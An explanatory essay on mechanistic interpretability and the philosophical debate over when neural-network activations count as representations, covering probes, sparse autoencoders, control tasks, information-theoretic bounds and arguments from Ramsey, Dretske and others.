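# When Neural Network Activations Count as Representations

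## What researchers find inside neural networks, and why the word "representation" is disputed

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the layers. No programmer decides what the numbers in the middle layers stand for, or whether they stand for anything. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines those numbers to find out how a network arrives at its output. Its researchers routinely report that a network "represents" dogs, nouns or positions on a game board, and philosophers and some of the researchers have asked what justifies the word.

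Researchers were looking for representations inside neural networks before there was a field devoted to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier responded to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. Other researchers then examined language networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. By mid-2024, researchers were studying models with billions of parameters, and automated methods were returning millions of candidate representations.

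### Activations and what they track

For each input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one for each unit (or "neuron") in the layer. This list, called the activation, is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. In a small modern language model, that is about four thousand dimensions.

In an invented example, someone feeds six photographs to an image classifier and, for each photograph, writes down one number from such a list, the value of a single hidden unit.

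| Photograph | Contains a dog? | Value of the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel on a lawn | yes | 4.1 |
| Terrier in a car | yes | 3.6 |
| Greyhound on a beach | yes | 2.9 |
| Cat on a sofa | no | 0.4 |
| Bowl of fruit | no | 0.1 |
| Horse in fog | no | 3.2 |

The value averages about 3.5 for photographs with a dog and 1.2 for those without, and guessing "dog" whenever it exceeds 2 gives the right answer for five of the six. An activation pattern is the way activations vary across many inputs like these. The pattern tracks a feature of the world if knowing the value improves one's guess about the feature. The table doesn't show whether later layers use the value. It also doesn't show why the horse scored 3.2, which could be an error about dogs or a correct reading of "four legs and fur".

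In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied units in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit fires for curves near one orientation and does not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated an image, one unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started. Other units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three shared.

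A pattern can also be spread across many units. A researcher can take a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, and the weights define a direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as such directions. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts this way, and substantial evidence against the claim that they encode all concepts this way.

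Most of the evidence comes from three tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as "contains a dog", from a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs and observe how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set; each learned unit, together with its direction, is called a latent. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used public autoencoders with about 32,000 latents for each layer of Llama 3.1, an open language model. One latent activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without intervention, the model continued the prompt "My favorite drink is" with margaritas and mojitos. When the researchers increased that latent's activation, the model continued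 with coffee.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability papers use "feature" for both the property of the photographs in the table above and the hidden value that rises and falls with it. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) collected examples of writers switching between these meanings. Olah and colleagues write that "neural networks consist of meaningful, understandable features", so features are inside the network. Elsewhere in the same essay, they describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", using the word for something in the picture.

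Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) lean the other way in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. They mostly use "feature" to mean something like "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout". Yet they also conclude that curve detectors, which are neurons, "are a feature". They say they found the term hard to define satisfactorily and thought it wise not to settle on a definition too early.

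Philosophers of mind usually separate these meanings by distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing. In a neural network, this is the value of a unit, a direction, or a region of activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a dog, a noun or a board position. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

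Content and vehicles raise separate research questions, and a researcher can make good progress on one and none on the other. One question about content is whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. Questions about vehicles include whether the model does this with single neurons or with directions that span several neurons, and in which layer. Olah and colleagues had already met the question about content. They complained that people lacked clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object", though the same neuron, with the same table of values, could be either.

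The word "feature" is ambiguous even when it refers only to vehicles. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of internal object that are called features: single neurons, directions, the dictionary elements that sparse autoencoders learn, and the nodes of circuits, which are subnetworks that researchers think are responsible for some behaviour. Definitions also differ in how much theory they contain. Ronge and colleagues call any unit of a sparse autoencoder a feature, regardless of what it does. Barez and colleagues use the word only for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By their definition, the dog unit in the table does not yet count as a feature, because nobody has intervened on it.

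### Three uses of "representation"

People use "representation" as loosely as "feature", and here the looseness does more damage.

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal activation. A well-known 2015 overview of deep learning by LeCun and colleagues describes a stack of modules that, starting with the raw input, each transform the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this engineering sense, which lets researchers compare and manipulate internal states without first settling what the states are about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suspect that it still depends on a stricter one, because researchers presumably chose the word on the assumption that activations encode something.

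A more demanding use requires the state to carry information about some particular thing. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, says that an internal state *r* represents *x* in this sense if *r* depends statistically on *x* and the dependence is not spurious. By that test, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement, and the dog unit would pass too if its pattern held up over more photographs. In practice, the two uses apply to nearly the same states, since every layer of a simple network is a function of the input and normally carries some information about it. But saying that layer 12 represents dogs makes a specific claim that could turn out false, whereas calling it a representation claims almost nothing.

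Philosophers usually use a stricter definition, in which a representation stands for something and so can be wrong. Williams and colleagues define representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. A component's function here is what it is for, whether that is determined by selection, training or its present role in the system.

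A horse mistaken for a dog in fog shows why function matters to representation. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that causes alone cannot determine what a state represents. If a state represents whatever triggers it, then a state triggered by dogs and by horses in fog correctly represents "dog, or horse in fog" and never mistakes a horse for a dog. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren raise it against claims about neural networks. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with seeing a face in an electrical outlet. If a region of the brain responds in the same way to faces and to outlets that look like them, and all it does is carry information, then it accurately indicates "face or outlet". Its response to the outlet is a mistake only if the region has a function, such as detecting other people.

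Baker and colleagues decline to rank the conceptions they describe and treat them as suited to different projects. Having several conceptions causes trouble mainly when someone gathers evidence for a weak claim and draws a strong conclusion. Landau and Keren's example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024 by Huh and colleagues, who checked whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also produce similar activations in another. They found that agreement rose as models grew larger and better, even between models trained on different kinds of data, and suggested that networks are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Their similarity scores measure representations in the engineering sense, so they cannot establish this conclusion, which is about what the activations stand for. In a 2026 follow-up, Gröger and colleagues found that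 chance agreement also increases with model size. Many of the reported effects disappeared once they controlled for this, though some more modest agreement remained.

Some writers apply the word to the trained network as a whole, in the way that a scale model represents a bridge. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that networks represent their targets in this sense, but only as highly idealised models do. He sees no warrant for a general belief that individual units or layers correspond to individual aspects of the target, and partly blames the language researchers use to describe these components, which leads readers to see more representation than anyone has established. Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to large models only after Duede wrote, so there is now more evidence about components, but his complaint about vocabulary still holds.

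### Three forms of reification

Reification is the mistake of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. In interpretability, the researcher usually supplies the abstraction, and the mistake takes three forms, each requiring different evidence.

Researchers can mistake a correlation for a function, as when a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether an image contains a dog and the researcher reports that the layer detects dogs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, identified regions of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the scenes. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights in place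 of trained ones. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted, with nontrivial accuracy, whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The network had learned nothing, so it had no sentiment detector. Traces of the words probably survived the random scrambling, and the probe learned to predict sentiment from them.

Researchers have devised controls for probes, and an intervention can test directly whether the network uses what the probe found. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims about features into six levels by the evidence they need. The lowest is that some decoder does better with the activation than without it. The highest is that an explanation in terms of the feature correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. A good probe result supports claims near the lowest level, but papers often word their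 conclusions as if it supported claims at the highest.

**Researchers can mistake a sparse autoencoder's latents for parts of the network.** Sparse autoencoders decompose any activations they are given. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which they produced apparently interpretable latents from language models with random weights, so finding such a latent is not enough to show that the network learned a corresponding part during training.

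Interventions reduce this danger but don't remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined Distributed Alignment Search, a method that searches for directions that behave, under intervention, like the variables of an algorithm the researcher has proposed. On two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, they found what they call parasite features, which pass the test by using pathways that run through other directions. The model then appears to implement a feature that it does not.

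Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct list of parts. A sparse autoencoder divides the same activations into fewer, coarser latents or more, finer ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Biologists count organs, cells and molecules all as parts of the same animal. If networks are similar, a latent can be a legitimate part for one purpose without being the correct part for every purpose.

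Nobody can read through millions of latents, so researchers have a second language model write a short description of each one based on the passages on which it fires. These labels can be wrong. In layer 29 of Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found a latent labeled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin" and appears to track the letters "coff". When they suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent therefore carries information and affects the output in a way that fits its pattern, even though its label is wrong. Another latent, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings.

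Other labels held up, including one for expressions of regret, mourning and sadness. Ronge and colleagues worked from selected examples and give no overall error rate, so it is unclear how often labels fail. The coffin case still shows that a faulty label can pass a casual check. Text about coffee activates the latent, so a researcher who never tested text about funerals would have had no reason to doubt the label.

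### Classical symbols and the question ahead

Many people who hear the word "representation" imagine something like a word written inside the machine. Philosophers call this a classical symbol, meaning a discrete internal token that keeps its identity across contexts and combines with other tokens by rules that depend on its form. In an ordinary computer program, the token DOG can be the same string in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and a rule can move it regardless of what it means. Language of Thought theories, which Baker and colleagues mention in passing, hold that some mental operations work only on representations with this sort of syntax. A hidden value that varies between 0.1 and 4.1 does not look much like a token, so someone could believe that a network represents dogs but deny that it contains a symbol for them.

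Researchers disagree about when an activation pattern counts as a representation of something. One view is that it only has to carry information about that thing. A stricter view adds that the network must use the information and that the pattern must be able to be wrong. Others reserve the word for symbols that combine by rules. A fourth view is that "representation" is only a way of describing a network, which researchers may keep only if it helps them.

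## The view that carrying information is enough, and what probes can show

On the most permissive view, an internal state represents anything it carries information about. Many machine learning researchers use the word "representation" this way. So do neuroscientists who describe neurons' activity as a representation of a stimulus property because the neurons respond to it. Baker and colleagues call this Level 1 of three levels at which researchers think about representation. At Level 2, the state must also be usable, meaning that its information bears on the system's goals, is in a format the system could read, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so the state has to affect something further along.

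Their example is a rat looking for food in a maze. At Level 1, activity in the rat's brain represents the texture of the walls if it varies with that texture. At Level 2, whether it represents texture depends on the task, because texture doesn't help the rat find its way through the maze but does help somewhat in climbing out. At Level 3, the activity represents texture only if it affects what the rat does or remembers.

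Level 1 has several advantages. A researcher needs only a set of inputs and the corresponding activations, and doesn't have to decide what the network's goals are or which of its parts read which others. Level 1 also lets researchers compare layers and models by degree. Under the information bottleneck principle, for example, the best representation for a task keeps all the information the task needs and discards the rest. A researcher can study how far a layer falls short of this ideal without first deciding whether the layer is a representation. Stricter views usually need the same evidence. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) makes carrying information the first of its three criteria. The other two are that the system uses the information and that the state can misrepresent.

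Baker and colleagues describe problems with this view. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of an object. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, but at Level 1 it doesn't, because it carries as much information about the object's location as before. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. They carry information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small bits of texture, so at Level 1 they represent all of these at once. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight, so at Level 1 they represent it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "representation" more narrowly, for things that stand for other things, as the symbol "2" stands for the number two.

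A defender of the permissive view can accept all these results and reply that "representation" means less than philosophers want it to. A more serious problem appears when researchers try to measure the information.

### Measuring information with a probe

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a property Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

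A yes/no property that holds for half of the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. One that holds for nine inputs in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because anyone who always guesses "yes" is already right most of the time. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the activation h. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the property and the activation:

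I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly for a real network, since the calculation requires the true probability of the property given every activation the network could produce. A probe supplies a substitute. For each activation, it outputs a probability for each possible answer, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. On average over new inputs, this loss equals H(Z|h) plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than H(Z|h), and therefore

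I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

Suppose that half of the photographs in a collection contain a dog, so the property has 1 bit of entropy, and that a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits on photographs not used in its training. It could reach that loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.87 every time. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about whether there is a dog. They may also carry the other 0.2 bits in a form the probe did not decode.

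The bound is only a lower limit on the information in a layer. A probe that learns nothing and always outputs 50% has a loss of 1 bit, which gives a bound of zero even if the layer holds the full bit. For this reason, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers who want to measure information should use the best probe they can train, however complicated, although the usual advice had been to keep probes simple. They trained deep probes to read parts of speech from a multilingual version of BERT. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits in their data and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about the tags, or about 94% of the entropy.

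Mutual information is a property of activations across many inputs. Harding points out that a single activation is a constant, and a constant has no mutual information with anything. At Level 1, "this activation represents a dog" is therefore shorthand for a claim about how activations vary across a collection of photographs.

### Why information alone cannot say where a property is represented

Pimentel and colleagues also proved a result that is awkward for anyone who uses information to find representations. It rests on the data-processing inequality, which states that a calculation on a signal can lose information about the world but never add any. A layer performs a calculation on the input, so its activations cannot carry more information about a property than the input does. If every sentence produces different activations, they cannot carry less either, because someone could in principle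 work back from the activations to the sentence and start again from there. For a sentence s and the activations h(s) that it produces,

I(Z;s) ≥ I(Z;h(s)) ≥ I(Z;s)

and so the two quantities are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that activations are unique, because two are vanishingly unlikely to coincide exactly in a continuous space. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). With probability one, a randomly initialised model gives different prompts different activations, and training by gradient descent doesn't change this. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they never found two prompts with the same final activation. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations. It tries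 vocabulary items at the first position until the activation there matches, then does the same at each later position.

At Level 1, every layer of such a model therefore represents everything the text determines, including each word's part of speech and whether the third word has an even number of letters. Because the theorem covers random weights, an untrained network represents all of this too. "Layer 12 represents sentiment" is true at this level, but the same is true of every other layer, and the researcher who wrote the sentence presumably meant to say something special about layer 12.

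This result applies only to whole activations. A single unit or direction can lose most of the information in the input, so the claim that one particular unit tracks dogs is still substantive. Even for whole activations, the result can fail if coarse rounding makes two different activations identical. But most probes read the whole activation, and for them the permissive view gives the same answer in almost every case.

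### Format, and the case for linear probes

The usual reply is that the format of the information matters as well as the amount, which moves from Level 1 to Level 2. Baker and colleagues give the retina as the classic example. Signals leaving the eye contain the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but in a tangled form. Later stages of the visual system rearrange that information until a simple decoder can extract it.

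A layer can carry information that a linear probe can't use. Suppose a layer has two units, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the property to detect is that exactly one unit is on. The layer carries the full bit of information about this property, because the two values determine the answer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the values and turns it into a probability. No weighted sum and threshold can get more than three of the four cases right, and the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is 1 bit, the same as giving both answers equal probability every time. Suppose the next layer passes on both values and adds a third unit that comes on only when the other two are both on. The sum of the first two values minus twice the third is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, so a linear probe can now get every case right. The mutual information is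 1 bit in both layers, but the amount a linear probe can use rises from 0 bits to 1.

In information theory, usable information is mutual information measured relative to a chosen family of decoders. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can increase from layer to layer, so researchers can use it to find where in a network a property becomes available. Baker and colleagues cite a study that supports a falsifiable claim about where an object's pose becomes available. In an image network trained only to categorise objects, a linear decoder could recover pose from the middle layers but not from the input or the output.

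Researchers usually choose linear decoders because these need less data and roughly approximate what the network could extract in one more step of processing. A unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs.

Using a linear probe assumes that the rest of the network can extract the same information the probe can. This is too strict if later layers can untangle information that a linear probe cannot. A person's brain, for example, can evidently decode objects from retinal signals, so if the standard is what later stages can decode, the retina represents objects for that person. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only to someone who has the key. The assumption is too lenient if the network has sparse connections and no later unit receives the particular weighted sum that the probe learned. A failed linear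 probe is also ambiguous, since the information may be absent or may be there in a format the probe can't read.

Harding would therefore choose the probe to suit the network, using linear probes where the downstream layers are linear and otherwise the simplest probes that reach a given level of success. Harding admits that exactly which probes qualify is an open problem. Pimentel and colleagues had already made a similar point. They showed that every layer has the same information, and concluded that probing research should instead study "ease of extraction", which they said hardly anyone had defined.

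### Whether the network or the probe did the work

Even a linear probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can recognise words from their activations can memorise each word's tag during training and then look it up.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers that take a word's context into account, and trained probes on about 40,000 sentences to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only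 by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first context layer | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

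The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular method for restraining probes, did not reliably help.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second context layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relied on it there. They also replaced ELMo's context layers with an untrained network, keeping the trained word vectors underneath. A linear probe still scored 96.3%, only 0.3 points below the trained second layer, but its selectivity was just 20.6. Training made more difference when the probe had to find which other word each word depends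 on grammatically, since that varies with the sentence. Accuracy on this task was 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first context layer.

Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table. Selecting probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also saw no difference, in terms of information, between a probe that learns a task from a layer and a layer that encodes the answer. Their own baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the probe's loss was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages.

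In Basque, BERT scored 0.06 bits below fastText. In theory this cannot happen, because BERT's activations determine which word they came from and so contain all the information in that word's fastText vector. The probe had failed to learn to extract that information from limited training data. Accessibility therefore matters even to people who set out to measure only information. On grammatical relations between words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, but by at most about 12%.

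Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accessibility in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the words' tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags. If the activations are arranged so that a probe learns the tags from a few examples, the later batches take few bits and the total is small. A probe that reaches the same accuracy only after memorising thousands of words requires far more bits. Voita and Titov also tried a method in which Alice sends the probe itself and its size counts toward the total, and the two methods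 gave similar results.

Description length separated real tags from random ones where accuracy did not. On ELMo's lowest layer, which does not use context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. By the second method, the real tags took 163 kilobits to send and the random ones 267. On the first context layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer test with ten versions of the probe. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten.

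They also compared ELMo with a copy whose context layers had random weights, using a larger set of part-of-speech data. The trained first context layer gave 97.8% accuracy and a description length of 209 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 273 kilobits for the random one. The description length for the lowest layer alone was 483 kilobits. Most of the improvement over the lowest layer therefore did not depend on training the context layers, since even random weights mix in some information about neighbouring words.

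### Baselines since 2021

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of these debates, points out that a probe's score, such as 87.8, can't be interpreted without something to compare it with. Belinkov recommends reporting a lower and an upper bound on performance and using control tasks for properties of words. Control tasks are harder to adapt to properties of whole sentences, so for those Belinkov recommends control datasets, in which every example has the same value for the property and a network trained on them has no reason to learn it. Belinkov thinks probes can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but doubts that they support absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

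Researchers now commonly follow the general advice, though they have not settled on one set of controls. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, still presents control tasks and selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. Many papers use a simpler version of the control task, in which they retrain the probe on shuffled labels. This catches a probe that fits noise, but it is an easy test to pass. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed. The best scored 63.6%, compared with 10.6% with shuffled labels and 10% for chance. A classifier that used only which words were in the text, without the network, scored 54.6%, and a probe on the network's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, scored 54.5%. The layers therefore accounted for only about nine points of the 53-point gain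 over shuffled labels.

For this reason, researchers now commonly compare probes with classifiers that use only surface features of the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used shuffled labels and a classifier given only short strings of characters. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, requires a randomised-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

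*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists three tests as standard for probes said to detect more than vocabulary: words the probe never saw in training, paraphrases, and examples in which a misleading surface cue appears with the opposite label. The paper left the paraphrase test to future work. Its probe for moral content used pairs of sentences with the same morally loaded verb, so that only the context could give the answer. The probe scored 0.85 on types of sentence it had not been trained on.

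Other controls are designed for the particular shortcut that a probe might take. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probed a 70-billion-parameter model for signs that it was about to respond in an unusual way. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the unusual responses, because the prompts that preceded those responses were more ambiguous. The difference between the two scores may also partly reflect the larger model's better processing of the prompt.

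*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a shortcut based on position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Activations from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. The real probes outscored this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

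Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether training contributed anything to the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for running the same analysis on a network with random weights and treating the result as the null hypothesis. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network or use a checkpoint from partway through training, depending on which explanation they want to rule out. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that controls from the probing literature had not been applied to the kind of direction it studied, and that they could not be used there without changes. It ran one control with random labels and another with random directions.

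A probe that beats all of these baselines supports the Level 2 claim that training has made the property easier to read from this layer than from the words. Interventions are still needed to test whether anything in the network uses the property.

### When different models have similar activations

Researchers also compare whole layers without choosing a property in advance. Two networks may have different numbers of units, so researchers can't always compare their activations directly. They give both networks the same inputs and make a table for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. If both networks have similar activations for a dog and a wolf, and very different ones for a dog and a teacup, their tables agree on those pairs. Neuroscientists call one version of this method representational similarity analysis.

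The method is closer to probing than it looks. Baker and colleagues note that the distances between a network's activations are enough to predict how well a linear decoder could separate the inputs into any two groups. If two networks have the same distances, the same yes/no properties can therefore be linearly decoded from both. They place the method at Level 2 because it compares formats as well as information but doesn't test how the networks use either.

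Huh and colleagues used comparisons of this kind when they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that larger and better networks converge on the structure of a single reality. They found agreement across different architectures and argued that neither architecture nor training method could explain it.

The 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues introduced a control for similarity scores, as Hewitt and Liang had for probe accuracy. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger's group proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with scale. After the group corrected for this, only agreement about local structure remained. They called this result "Aristotelian", in contrast to the Platonic one.

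Landau and Keren's objection would apply even if the correction had changed nothing. They distinguish two readings of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that models trained on large amounts of data arrive at similar statistical models of whatever generated the data. The ambitious reading is that they recover the structure of reality itself. Huh and colleagues invite the ambitious reading when they appeal to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is. Landau and Keren argue that this reading requires an account of what the activations represent, which a similarity score cannot provide. Suppose one network responds to dogs and another to fluffy things. Their similarity tables could be identical on a set of photographs in which all the dogs are fluffy and nothing else is. This is a version of Fodor's disjunction problem, and a larger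 model or a better-calibrated score would not solve it.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the modest reading, which is enough for many purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to transfer a probe from one model to another needs the two models to arrange their information in similar ways, but doesn't need to know whether either has captured reality.

Landau and Keren suggest that a better version of the hypothesis would be about what the activations do for a model in particular tasks. Researchers can already begin to study this with neural stitching, which feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. Baker and colleagues assign this technique to Level 3. If the second network still does its job nearly as well, its later layers can use the first network's activations.

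## The view that a representation must be used and must be able to be wrong

At Baker and colleagues' Level 3, a state represents something only if it affects what happens later in the system. The philosopher William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that even this requirement is too weak. In many theories of brains and neural networks, a state counts as a representation because it responds reliably to some condition and then influences other states. Ramsey calls such states receptors, and argues that they are only relays and that the word "representation" adds nothing to a description of what they do.

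Ramsey began to have doubts in the mid-1980s as a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers were building early neural network models. He asked how the models' internal nodes were supposed to function as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" He thinks anyone who calls a physical state a representation must explain how it serves as one in its system, and he calls this the job description challenge. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the challenge with a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. When asked how, the physiologist describes the kidney's tissues and hormones. This description explains the filtering well but gives no reason to call any part of it representation.

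Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, lists three conditions a state must meet to fit Ramsey's job description for a representation. The state must have content of its own, unlike a road sign, which means something only because people interpret it. It must interact causally with other states. And its content must matter, either to how the system works or to the best explanation of how it works.

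Receptors fail the third condition. Pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the round. Nobody says that the pin represents the trigger, because the mechanical explanation is already complete. Ramsey says the same about the cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists call edge detectors. His argument would also apply to the hidden unit in the table of dog photographs. If the unit's value rises when there is a dog and a later unit adds that value to a sum, it is unclear what saying that the unit represents dogs adds to the explanation.

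Ramsey exempts internal models, whose structure matches that of the thing they model. A system can work out something about the world by operating on such a model, and its success would be hard to explain if the model's parts did not stand for parts of the world. He finds such models mainly in theories in which the mind manipulates symbols.

Sprevak replies that neuroscientists and neural network researchers also explain success by appealing to internal models. An edge detector is part of an animal's model of the scene, and its activity stands in for an edge when the animal acts on that model. The cell's reliable response to edges may determine what it is about, while its role in explaining the animal's success makes it a representation. Ramsey himself insists that what a state is about and what makes it a representation are separate questions, so a receptor could fail the job description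 in isolation but meet it as part of the right system.

Morgan argues that, properly defined, receptors and structural models are the same thing. But Morgan finds such structures in plants too, so this doesn't help people who want representation to be a mark of the mind. *Representation Re-construed* defends receptors as representations, but only in systems that people construe as organisms, which excludes guns. Whether the dog unit represents anything would then depend on how people think of image classifiers, so no experiment on the classifier could settle the question.

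### How function is supposed to help

Sprevak's reply depends on a notion of success, which many philosophers derive from biological function. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, even if it pumps badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories usually hold that an item's function is what things of its type were selected for. Some count learning as a kind of selection. Since an item can fail to perform its function, a state with the function of carrying information can be wrong.

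In Fred Dretske's theory, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold, given the state and normal background circumstances. A state therefore cannot indicate something false, so indication alone cannot explain how a representation can be wrong. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If training kept the dog unit because it indicated dogs, then when a horse in fog activates the unit, it fails to perform its function and misrepresents the horse as a dog.

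Ramsey used a gun's firing pin as a counterexample to this theory. Gunsmiths put the pin in the gun because its movement depends reliably on the trigger, so it has the function of responding to the trigger, and it can malfunction. A function sets a standard for working correctly, but firing pins and kidneys have functions too, so having one is not enough to make something a representation.

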